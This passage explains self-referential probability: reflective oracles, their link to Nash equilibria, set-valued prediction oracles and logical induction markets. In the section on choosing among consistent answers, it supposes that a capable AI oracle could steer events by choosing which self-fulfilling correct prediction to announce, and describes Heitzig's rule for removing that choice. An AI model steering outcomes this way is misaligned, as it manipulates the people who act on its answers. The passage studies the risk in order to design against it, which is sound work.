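P also cannot assign probability 1 to the claim that it is coherent and obeys the reflection principle, even if the claim is true. The proof uses a sentence G equivalent to P('G') < 1. If P(G) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. So P(G) = 1, and P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P('G') is below 1. The reflection principle permits this, because P can also assign probability 1 to the claims that P('G') is above 0.9999, above 0.99999 and so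 on. But if P also assigned probability 1 to the claim that it was coherent and obeyed the principle, then, given that claim, P('G') < 1 would imply P('G') = 1, and P would assign probability 1 to a contradiction.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) reaches a similar limit from a different starting point. It takes a minimal set of axioms for probabilities that apply to sentences about probability, and adds the rule that whoever is certain of something is certain of being certain. A liar sentence shows that the axioms and the rule are inconsistent together. The proof relies on assigning probability 1 to a consequence of the rule, so it does not rule out a reasoner that always follows the rule without being certain that it does.

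The purpose of the 2013 work was to let an AI trust its successors, but Yudkowsky did not claim that the result achieved this. That would require a computable version of the result and a worked example of an agent that used it.

### The definition

Reflective oracles apply the same idea to programs. Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2015, *Forum Digest*) reports that Benja Fallenstein first built a version in the language of set theory and Christiano suggested stating it with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

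The machines in question can do two things that an ordinary program cannot. They can toss a coin with any rational probability of heads, and they can consult an oracle O. A question to the oracle consists of a machine M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and it means roughly "Does M return 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and M may consult the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues call O reflective if it meets two conditions for every p and every M that stops with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1:

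- if Pr(M returns 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with probability 1;
- if Pr(M returns 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with probability 1.

If M returns 1 with probability exactly p, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. Calls are independent, even repeated calls with the same question. To specify an oracle, we therefore only need to give the probability that it answers 1 to each question.

An answer of 1 always means that M's probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 always means that it is at most p. A program can therefore approximate M's probability to any desired precision by repeatedly halving the range. For example, if the answer is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0.75, the probability lies between those two numbers, and the next query can use p = 0.625.

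Machines that might run forever need a separate rule. In an early version, the oracle answered 0 about any machine that was not sure to stop. This also made it a halting oracle, because one could find out whether an ordinary program stops by asking about a machine that runs the program and then returns 1. The later version leaves the answers about such machines partly open. Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.5. Between these values it is free to answer either way, as though the missing 0.2 could go to either output.

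### Why a reflective oracle exists

The proof is easiest to picture for a single question, such as the one posed by the liar machine M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), the oracle's version of program D. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. M then returns 1 with probability 1 − x, so the only permitted value is 1 when x is below 0.5 and 0 when x is above it. If x is exactly 0.5, every value from 0 to 1 is permitted.

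We can graph this with x on the horizontal axis and the permitted values on the vertical axis. The graph runs along the top until x = 0.5, drops straight down, and continues along the bottom. A self-consistent x is one of its own permitted values, so it lies where the graph meets the diagonal from bottom left to top right. They meet at x = 0.5, halfway down the vertical drop. Without the freedom to randomize at ties, the graph would have a gap there and miss the diagonal.

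Kakutani's theorem extends this picture to many dimensions. Let A be a non-empty set of points in ordinary space that is compact (closed and bounded) and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose f assigns to each point x of A a set f(x) of points of A. The theorem guarantees a point x that belongs to f(x) if each f(x) is non-empty and convex and the graph of f is closed. A closed graph means that if the points x₁, x₂, ... approach x, the points y₁, y₂, ... approach y, and each yₙ belongs to f(xₙ), then y belongs to f(x). There are infinitely many questions one can ask an oracle, so Fallenstein and colleagues use a version for infinitely many dimensions that Ky Fan published in 1952.

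Each point in the space A consists of a candidate oracle and a table of the machines' behavior. It assigns every question a number query(M, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1, and every machine a number eval(M), meant to be the probability that M returns 1. These numbers can take any values between 0 and 1 and need not be consistent with one another. A is convex, because any weighted average of two points in A is also in A, and it is compact by Tychonoff's theorem.

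The map f takes a table to the set of tables that would be correct responses to it. The new query(M, p) must be 1 if the old eval(M) is above p, and 0 if the old eval(M) is below p. If the old eval(M) equals p, the new query(M, p) can be anything from 0 to 1.

The new eval(M) depends on only one step of M's computation. The machine that remains after that step counts as another machine, with its own entry in the table. If M's first step is an ordinary computation that leads to N, the new eval(M) is the old eval(N). If M first tosses a coin that leads to N with probability r and to N′ otherwise, the new eval(M) is r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′). If M first queries the oracle, the same rule applies, with the probability of each answer taken from the query table. If M has stopped with output 0 or 1, the new eval(M) is that output. Each entry depends on at most three others, so a correct response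 can be defined without running any machine to the end.

The theorem's conditions hold. Every table has at least one correct response. The set of correct responses is convex because the rules either fix an entry or allow it any value from 0 to 1. To see that the graph is closed, suppose a sequence of tables approaches a limit in which eval(M) is above p. From some point on, eval(M) is above p in the sequence too, so the correct responses all have query(M, p) = 1, and so does their limit. The same argument works when eval(M) is below p in the limit. If eval(M) equals p there, query(M, p) can take any value from 0 to 1, so there is nothing to check. The equations for eval also carry over to the limit.

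At ties, the oracle must be free both to give either answer and to randomize. If it had to answer 0 at a tie, the graph would not be closed, because the correct answer would be 1 as eval(M) fell towards p from above but 0 in the limit. If it could choose 0 or 1 at a tie but could not randomize, the set of correct responses would not be convex, and the liar machine would have no solution.

The theorem supplies a table that is a correct response to itself, and the table's query entries define the oracle. By induction on n, eval(M) is at least the probability that M returns 1 within n steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M returns 0 within n steps. If M is certain to stop with 0 or 1, both bounds converge to the probability that M returns 1 as n grows, so eval(M) equals that probability. The rules for query then become the two conditions in the definition.

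This proof does not show how to find the oracle, but a more elementary proof for a finite list of questions does, by turning the problem into a game. Suppose there are n questions, the machines in them ask the oracle only about questions on the list, and no machine makes more than B calls. Fallenstein and colleagues build a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two moves. Each question has a main player, whose probability of choosing 1 at equilibrium is a suitable probability for the oracle's answer. A machine may ask the same question twice and must get independent answers, but a player moves only once, so copies of the main player supply the extra answers. Each copy plays a variant of Matching Pennies against its own opponent, with payoffs that force the copy to use the same probability as the main player. The game for the liar machine has three players. Any algorithm that finds an equilibrium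 of the game also finds an oracle for the list.

### The liar and the truth-teller

The oracle randomizes its answer about the liar machine only at the threshold of 0.5. When asked whether the liar returns 1 with probability above 0.4, it always answers 1, and for 0.6 it always answers 0. If the liar instead queries the oracle about 0.3, its probability of returning 1, which is 1 − x, must equal 0.3, so the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7. These figures match those for Yudkowsky's 30% sentence, where P assigned probability 0.7 to the sentence's probability being at or above the threshold.

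A machine can also return the oracle's answer unchanged: M = O(M, 0.5). Again let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, which is now also the probability that M returns 1. If x is above 0.5, the oracle must always answer 1, so x = 1. If x is below 0.5, it must always answer 0, so x = 0. If x is exactly 0.5, the oracle may give either answer. So 0, 0.5 and 1 are all self-consistent, and the definition favours none of them.

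This machine is the counterpart of the truth-teller, the sentence "This sentence is true", which is not paradoxical, but nothing settles whether it is true. In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, qmaurmann (2014) set out to analyse a probabilistic version of the truth-teller by proving a probabilistic form of Löb's theorem. In ordinary logic, Löb's theorem shows that a similar sentence, "This sentence is provable", is provable. No such theorem determines what the oracle machine M returns. One reflective oracle makes M always return 1, another makes it always return 0, and both are correct about every machine they cover.

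### An agent that asks one question

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted such oracles in order to describe agents that reason perfectly about a world containing other such agents. In classical game theory, a game's description lists its players separately from everything else. The paper's agents instead have a program that simulates the world, and other agents are parts of that program, just as rocks and clouds are.

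The agents follow causal decision theory, which rates an action by what it would cause. The rating of action 1 is the average utility of running the world program with the agent's output replaced by 1 and nothing else changed. An agent cannot find this average by running the simulation many times, because two such agents would simulate each other forever. But it only needs to know which action has the higher average, and the oracle can determine that.

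Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a machine that runs the world once with each action, gets utilities u(0) and u(1), and then returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

The formula turns a difference between −1 and 1 into a probability between 0 and 1, so E returns 1 more than half the time exactly when action 1 is better on average. The agent therefore only needs to query O(E, 1/2) and take the action it returns. In the paper's simplest world, the agent gets $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. If utility is dollars divided by 20, E returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is less than 1/2, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent gets $20. With three or more actions, the agent compares the first two, then the better of those with the third, and so on.

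E can simulate a world with other agents without an endless regress, because each of those agents makes one call to the oracle and stops. E gets the oracle's answer without running the machine that the query is about.

Suppose two of these agents play Matching Pennies, with heads written as 1 and tails as 0, and let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player has chosen heads, heads beats tails by 1 for the first player, so the first player's comparison machine returns 1. If the second player has chosen tails, it returns 0. It therefore returns 1 with probability q. The second player's comparison machine returns 1 when the first player has chosen tails, which has probability 1 − p.

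Suppose q is above 1/2. The oracle's answer makes the first player choose heads, so p = 1. Then 1 − p = 0, so the oracle's answer makes the second player choose tails, and q = 0, a contradiction. If q is below 1/2, then p = 0, which makes q = 1, another contradiction. So q = 1/2. The second player can mix like this only if 1 − p is 1/2, so p = 1/2 as well. The randomness comes from the oracle, since neither player's program for choosing a move contains a coin-tossing instruction.

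The result is the Nash equilibrium of the game, in which each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best against what the others do. A player with two actions therefore chooses 1 for certain if it is better, 0 for certain if that is better, and any mixture if they are equal. These are the two conditions on a reflective oracle, applied to the player's comparison machine with p = 1/2. So in general, the agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective about their comparison machines.

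The equivalence depends on the oracle's answers being independent. If the oracle gave everyone the same answer to the same question, the second player in Matching Pennies could ask the first player's question, learn which side the first player was about to choose, and win every time.

Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the converse, that every equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. Many oracles correspond to each equilibrium, since two oracles can agree about a game and still treat the truth-teller machine differently. The relation is therefore not strictly one-to-one, as jessicata describes it.

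Proving that perfect prediction is possible doesn't settle what an agent should do with its predictions, and a Nash equilibrium is not always what one would want from ideal reasoners. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two of these agents will both defect, even if their programs are identical. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, who had sketched much the same link between self-describing probabilities and Nash equilibrium in 2013, already saw this as a flaw to repair. Taylor later tried to combine the oracles with updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for all the situations it might face. She found the attempt unsatisfactory because the agent treated its choice as determining only the actions of its exact copies.

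### What the oracle gives up

A reflective oracle meets two of the first section's four requirements on the predictor, because it always answers and it covers machines that consult it. It is not deterministic, and it is right only in the sense that it never puts a machine's probability on the wrong side of p. These limitations don't matter for an ordinary program that stops, because such a program returns 1 with probability 0 or 1, so the oracle's answer at p = 1/2 is the program's output.

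That strength on ordinary programs makes the oracle uncomputable. Suppose a program that can toss coins could reproduce the oracle's answers. A second program could work through the possible coin tosses until one answer had a total probability above one third, then report that answer. This second program would be deterministic, would always answer, and would be right about every ordinary program that stops, because the wrong answer has probability zero there. But it would also be an ordinary program, so the diagonal argument rules it out. Some reflective oracles are nonetheless limit-computable.

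Unlike a machine with a halting oracle, a machine with a reflective oracle can reason about worlds made of machines with the same oracle. Solomonoff induction and AIXI both have versions that use reflective oracles, and the Solomonoff version can consider environments that contain the predictor. jessicata describes reflective oracles as a useful model but not a full solution to the problem of predicting a world from inside it. Fallenstein and colleagues suggest only that the model may help people see which features of real agents come from their limited computing power and which come from being part of the world they reason about.

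### Choosing among consistent answers

Ordinary games have the same structure as the truth-teller machine. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each wants to keep left if the other does and right if the other does. The equations for their comparison machines have three solutions: both keep left, both keep right, or each chooses a side with probability one half. In the third, they crash half the time, although both reason perfectly and neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Which solution occurs depends on the oracle, and the existence proof establishes only that at least one oracle exists.

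Economists faced this problem long before anyone applied it to programs. In 1928 Morgenstern argued that public predictions of social events were impossible because people would react to them. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 with an existence proof. They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Kakutani's generalizes, to show that some prediction would come true once announced. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, retells this history and argues that the difficulty now is that several such predictions usually exist.

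Heitzig's example is a founder who asks an AI oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer and use it to decide whether to fund her. If the oracle announces 0.1, the chance of success becomes 0.1, and the same is true of 0.8 and 0.9. Any of these answers would be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one it should report. Heitzig accepts that the answer changes the world, since people consult oracles to act on what they hear, but he worries that a capable system could learn to steer events by choosing among correct answers. He therefore wants a rule, fixed in advance, that leaves the system no choice.

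The rule has the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle reports the set C, and f(∅) the probability if it declines to answer. Requiring only that f(C) belong to C does not guarantee a smallest set, because {0.1} and {0.9} can both satisfy this requirement but have no common part, and the whole range from 0 to 1 always satisfies it. Heitzig's stronger requirement allows for readers who narrow the answer down and act on part of it. C must consist of exactly the values f(C′), where C′ runs through all the subsets of C, including C itself and the empty set.

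Let F(C) be the set of all those values. The requirement is then F(C) = C. If C grows, it has more subsets, so F(C) grows or stays the same. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a map with this property on a collection of sets like this one has a smallest fixed point. The theorem doesn't require continuity and, unlike Kakutani's, identifies a particular solution. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report this smallest fixed point. It is never empty, since it must contain f(∅), and it contains only the usual single probability if the announcement doesn't affect the outcome.

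Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives the smallest fixed point. In Heitzig's numerical version of the startup story, the chance of success without an answer is 0.4, and uncertainty in the report pulls the outcome back towards that figure. The first step gives {0.4}, the second adds about 0.31, and the process ends with everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some scattered points up to 0.40. The final set includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because the process starts below 0.8 and moves down. A second rule, which also requires the set to include every self-consistent single number, gives the range from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig accepts that choosing between the two rules is a real decision, which the designers have to make even if the oracle does not.

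The rule also makes the answer depend partly on f(∅). Suppose an oracle announces the probability that drivers will keep right. Drivers keep right if the number is above 1/2, keep left if it is below, and toss a coin if it is exactly 1/2. If they would also toss a coin without an announcement, the first step gives {1/2}, the second adds nothing, and the answer is 1/2. If they would all have kept right without an announcement, the answer is 1. The rule is neutral and leaves the oracle no discretion in either case, but in the first case it selects the equilibrium in which drivers crash half the time. Announcing 0 or 1 would have been just as accurate and would have prevented every crash.

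## Probabilities for unproved mathematics: logical induction

A reflective oracle never has to guess the output of an ordinary program that stops, but people and computers often do because they run out of time first. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) studies reasoners with this limitation and proves that a program can assign probabilities to mathematical statements in a way that meets twelve requirements from earlier work.

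Someone who knows a computer's program may still be unsure of its output, for either of two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss they didn't see, or the program may calculate something they haven't worked out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. The second kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty. Thinking can resolve it without new evidence from the world, whereas the result of the coin toss has to be observed.

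### Why coherent probabilities require omniscience

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that it is true. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ" is also true, and anyone could prove it by calculating the digit. The laws of probability say that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so a reasoner who obeys them must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner must be certain that φ is false, by the same argument. Assigning φ the natural probability of 10% therefore breaks the laws in either case. Coherence requires logical omniscience, which means assigning probability 1 to everything provable and 0 to everything refutable. The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950.

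The best-known argument for these laws has the same flaw. Bruno de Finetti showed that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money, like the two rain tickets at 55 cents each. But if someone will buy or sell a $1 ticket on φ for 10 cents, a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can always take the winning side. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the customer doesn't.

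Ian Hacking in 1967, and later Christiano, proposed applying the law about implications only once someone has proved the implication. This removes the need for omniscience but leaves open what to believe before the proof. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, gives examples in his slides on the paper. The probability that an unseen ten-sided die shows a 7 stays at 10% however long one thinks about it, but the probability that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7 might start at 10%, fall to 1% after a day's work and end at 0. Critch adds that 50% would have been a worse starting point than 10%, and asks for a theory that implies this.

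### Seventeen requirements

Nobody could say what would count as a solution, so researchers listed properties a good reasoner should have and looked for connections and conflicts among them. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen of these properties.

Some requirements concern the time and effort of computing the probabilities. A program should be able to calculate them and keep refining them, as Good required. It should also be fast enough to use, and Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that any solution would have to draw on computational complexity theory. Leonard Savage asked in 1967 for a theory that accounted for the time and effort of thinking, so that a reasoner could concentrate on the claims that matter to its decisions.

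Other requirements concern logical relations between claims. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that the beliefs a reasoner would reach after thinking forever should be coherent. This is a weak requirement by itself. Suppose a program cannot output both 0 and 1 on input 7. A reasoner could be 100% sure that it outputs 0 and 100% sure that it outputs 1 until the program stopped, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit. Good and Hacking therefore wanted the reasoner to be approximately coherent as soon as it knew that the two claims excluded each other. Conditional probabilities should also roughly obey Bayes' theorem. Hacking and Eells wanted reasoners against whom nobody could run a Dutch book in practice.

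A third group of requirements is about learning. Savage thought a reasoner who knows nothing more specific should go by frequencies, and give a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of pi being a 7. Calibration, which goes back at least to Pascal, requires that about 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% turn out to be true. Rudolf Carnap's non-dogmatism rules out certainty without proof. Demski extended it in 2012 to infinite sets of axioms, requiring that if a set is consistent, the probability that all its axioms are true is positive. With enough time, the reasoner should also predict sequences as well as Solomonoff induction does. Gaifman inductivity requires that a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a universal claim, and finds that they all hold, approach certainty that the claim is true.

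Two desiderata are about the reasoner's view of itself. Jaakko Hintikka wrote in 1962 that people who know something should know that they know it. Garrabrant and colleagues are not sure this is desirable, because it is unclear where the regress should stop. Self-trust, which they trace to Hilbert, means expecting one's later beliefs to be more accurate than one's present ones. The remaining two desiderata are that a reasoner should have something sensible to say about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, and that it should give a new theory credit for explaining old evidence, as physicists did when general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit.

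### The conflict over universal claims

No reasoner can meet all seventeen requirements. Garrabrant and colleagues state that three of them, computability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity, cannot all be met together, and Tarski's theorem from the previous section shows why.

A reasoner whose final beliefs are coherent and Gaifman inductive gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. It is right about simple claims such as 2 + 3 = 5 because the axioms settle them. Now suppose it is right about each instance of a claim that every number has some property. If every instance is true, Gaifman inductivity makes the reasoner certain of the general claim, and if one is false, coherence gives the general claim probability 0. The same step works for more complicated claims built from it. No program can converge on these beliefs. If one did, the language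 of arithmetic could describe it, and the formula "this program's answers converge to 1" would pick out exactly the true sentences, which Tarski proved no formula in that language can do.

In 2013 Will Sawin and Demski showed that weakening coherence doesn't help. As Garrabrant and colleagues describe the result, an ideal belief state has no computable approximation if it is non-dogmatic, Gaifman inductive and coherent even in a very weak sense.

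Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, and several co-authors had called for both non-dogmatism and Gaifman inductivity, and in 2013 they defined a probability distribution over logical sentences that has both properties. The distribution exists, but the theorem shows that no program can converge on it, so it fails the test that Leike and Hutter later set for a useful ideal. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a program, so they had to drop a requirement, and they dropped Gaifman inductivity.

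### Two methods that each did half the work

The conflict Soares described, between respecting logical relations and learning from frequencies, was different because no theorem ruled out a method that did both.

*Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Garrabrant, Fallenstein and others, deals with logical relations. It requires, roughly, that a reasoner exploit any pattern in what is provable not much later than a polynomial-time program can identify it. More precisely, the requirement has three conditions. The probability of a contradiction must approach 0. If a polynomial-time program lists sentences that each provably imply the next, the probability given to the nth sentence on day n must converge as n grows. If such a program lists triples of claims of which exactly one must be true, the sum of the probabilities given to the nth triple on day n must approach 1. The paper proves that a method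 meeting all three conditions exists.

These conditions allow many different assignments of probabilities. Dividing a digit from 0 to 9 by 3 leaves a remainder of 0 for four digits (0, 3, 6 and 9), 1 for three and 2 for three. The sensible probabilities of these remainders for a distant digit of pi are therefore 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but the conditions also allow 1, 0 and 0, since those add up to 1 too.

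Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) deal with frequencies in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. Their forecaster predicts the results of calculations that are too large to run from the results of smaller ones, but it may have to make any number of further predictions before it learns whether an earlier one was right. They prove that in this setting even the best possible forecaster may not have average regret that shrinks to zero, where regret measures how much better a rival forecaster did.

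An example from *Logical Induction* shows how this can happen. Suppose claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the claims in a group are true if a certain hard-to-calculate digit of pi is even, and false if it is odd. The right probability for each claim is 50%. But after the fourth group, 1,000 of the 1,111 claims depend on a single digit. If that digit is even, a rival forecaster who calls every claim true will be far ahead, and after the next group he may be far behind. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor therefore score forecasters only on claims spaced far enough apart to be independent. With this scoring, their algorithm eventually makes the best available predictions, though their bounds on how long it takes are very weak.

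The two methods would be hard to combine because a forecaster scored on one list of claims has no incentive to make its answers fit those it gives on another list, and a rule about which answers fit together doesn't involve frequencies. Logical induction penalizes both kinds of mistake in the same way.

### The criterion

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 0.7 must buy or sell shares in it at 70 cents. A good reasoner should not lose unlimited amounts of money to anyone who uses a feasible strategy. Garrabrant and colleagues make this exact with four definitions.

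A *deductive process* is a program that produces a growing list of established sentences. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, where Pₙ(φ) is the price of a share in φ on day n. These prices are the reasoner's probabilities.

A *trader* is a rule that produces a set of orders for each day. The orders can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the number of shares ordered. A trader is efficient if a program can write down its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

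A world is plausible on day n if it assigns true or false to every sentence, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything on the deductive process's list true. On each day, a trader's cash and shares have a value in each plausible world. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and all plausible worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

A market is a logical inductor if it satisfies the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficient trader exploit it. Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the sentence is on the list, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever while having risked only a limited amount. The market is not a logical inductor because this trader exploits it.

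A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose "φ or ψ" has a proof, but neither φ nor ψ does. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the proof appears, in every remaining plausible world at least one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

The criterion weakens de Finetti's by considering only strategies that a polynomial-time program can find. It also allows any trader to make a limited profit, such as the dollar that the bookmaker can win by knowing one digit of pi.

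### One trader and one mispriced pattern

In the earlier example of the remainders of distant digits of pi when divided by 3, the market sets prices on day n for three claims about the nth digit in some hard-to-calculate series. Suppose the prices keep coming out at 48, 36 and 36 cents, which add up to $1.20.

A trader sells one share in each claim and receives $1.20. Exactly one of the claims is true, so he will owe exactly $1 and gain 20 cents whatever the digit is. But all three claims may be true in some plausible world until the deductive process rules that world out. In that world he owes $3 and is down $1.80, so he waits until the outcome is settled before selling again. The wait may be very long, and he may notice the outcome late because his computing time is limited, but this only delays his profit. He never risks more than $1.80, and after a hundred rounds he is $20 ahead. If the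 market made this mistake on infinitely many days, he would exploit it, so the total price must eventually stay below $1.20.

His orders also have to be continuous. He could sell nothing when the total is $1.10 or less, a full share of each when it is $1.20 or more, and a proportional amount in between, such as half a share of each at $1.15. Other traders use narrower margins, and some buy when the total is below $1. Together they force the total towards exactly $1.

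The trader uses no information about pi, only the fact that a remainder after division by 3 must be 0, 1 or 2. In Solomonoff induction each hypothesis has to predict all the data, but in logical induction a trader can contribute by betting against one inconsistency in the probabilities that result from the other traders' bets.

### Building a market that no efficient trader can exploit

The existence proof constructs the prices day by day. It starts with a list of all efficient traders. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it always finishes in polynomial time, so the construction pairs every program with every polynomial and uses the polynomial as a time limit. Each pair defines a trader. If the program produces valid orders for day n within the limit, the trader places those orders, and otherwise it trades nothing. The list contains all the efficient traders and only those.

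Next, the construction caps the traders' losses. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each day it scales down a copy's orders, if necessary, so that the copy cannot lose more than its budget in any plausible world. A copy that has lost its whole budget in some plausible world stops trading. Any trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so one of its copies has a large enough budget to trade exactly as the original would.

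All the copies then merge into a single trading firm. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), and trader k joins on day k. The weighted budgets of all the copies add up to $2, so the firm can lose at most $2 on them in total. If any copy's profits have no upper limit, then the firm's don't either. It is therefore enough to find prices at which this firm cannot exploit the market.

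The firm's orders depend on today's prices, and today's prices have to take account of its orders. The proof handles this circularity with a rule that raises a price by $1 for each share the firm wants to buy and lowers it by $1 for each share the firm wants to sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. For example, if the price is 50 cents, an order to buy 0.1 shares raises it to 60 cents, and an order to sell 0.1 shares lowers it to 40 cents. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys shares only in sentences priced at $1 and sells shares only in sentences priced at $0, and neither kind of trade can make a profit.

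Suppose only two traders trade shares of φ. When the price is x, one wants 0.8 − x shares and the other wants 0.4 − 2x, where a negative number means selling. Their orders add up to 1.2 − 3x, which is zero when x = 0.4. At 40 cents the first trader buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4, so the firm's net trade is zero. If φ turns out to be true, the first trader gains 24 cents and the second loses 24 cents. A trader who keeps losing will reach the limit of his budget, and his orders will then affect the price less.

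The program only needs prices close enough to a fixed point that the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist, and the program finds them by trying one list of prices after another. It can check each list against every combination of true and false because the firm's orders mention only finitely many sentences. The firm's total gains can then never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so the firm does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

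The proof for reflective oracles uses a similar fixed-point theorem, Kakutani's, but it needs an exact solution for infinitely many questions at once. A program can find the solution for a market because it only has to be approximate and cover finitely many sentences each day. Logical induction is therefore possible in the middle sense described in the first section, since a program meets the criterion but nobody could run it usefully.

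### Two requirements that follow from the criterion

The criterion enforces approximate coherence, as the trader who sold remainders shows, and it also enforces learning from frequencies. Suppose that for a series of distant digits of pi, the market keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 6 cents. A trader buys one share, waits for the outcome and buys again. A thousand shares cost him $60, and about a hundred of them pay $1 each, so he gains about $40. If he could repeat this indefinitely, his gains would have no limit. The criterion rules that out, so the price must approach 10 cents.

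This argument assumes that the digits look random, which Garrabrant and colleagues define to mean that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence in which 7s have a different long-run frequency. Nobody has proved this about pi. If it were false, traders would have a pattern to exploit. A stronger version of the theorem adopts the idea of scoring only widely spaced claims, and it gives 50% for the claims that come in ever larger groups.

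The proof of non-dogmatism uses a different kind of trader. Suppose nobody can refute φ, but its price falls towards zero. A trader with $1 spends up to 50 cents on one share when the price drops below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when it drops below 25, and so on. He never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares he owns grows without limit. Because φ cannot be refuted, there is always a plausible world in which it is true and each share is worth $1. His plausible wealth therefore has no upper limit, even if none of the shares ever pays out. So the price cannot fall to zero, and by a similar argument the price of a sentence that has no proof cannot rise to $1.

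A more elaborate argument shows that a logical inductor also assigns a limiting probability above zero to the axioms in a consistent set all being true. It therefore avoids the problem that Solomonoff induction has with Peano arithmetic.

Non-dogmatism also shows what the loss of Gaifman inductivity means. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. On day n, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic gives some probability to the claim that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this probability approaches 1 as n grows. But Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic then cannot prove its own consistency, so by the form of non-dogmatism that Garrabrant and colleagues prove, the inductor never approaches certainty that there is no contradiction of any length. Under Gaifman's requirement it would have to, because every case holds.

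### A sentence about its own price

A sentence can also refer to its own price. For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, χₙ is true and a share is worth $1, so traders should buy. If the price is 80 cents or more, χₙ is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, no price would be stable, by the same diagonal argument as before.

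Continuous orders prevent the problem, because a trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must trade no shares at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, and that for any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the corresponding price approaches p dollars.

Each χₙ is still either true or false, depending on which side of 80 cents the price falls. But the price is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell in time which side it will be on. If the price looked more than 80% likely to fall below 80 cents, traders would buy, and if it looked less likely than that, they would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think the following claim is: "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." As the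 time approaches, growing confidence in the claim is a reason to doubt it, and vice versa.

Christiano's probabilities gave a similar answer to the sentence about 30%, and reflective oracles answer such questions by tossing coins. A logical inductor doesn't need coins, because the digits of the price that traders cannot respond to have the same effect. It also has a similar limitation, in that its beliefs about its own current probabilities become accurate, but always with a small margin of error near any threshold.

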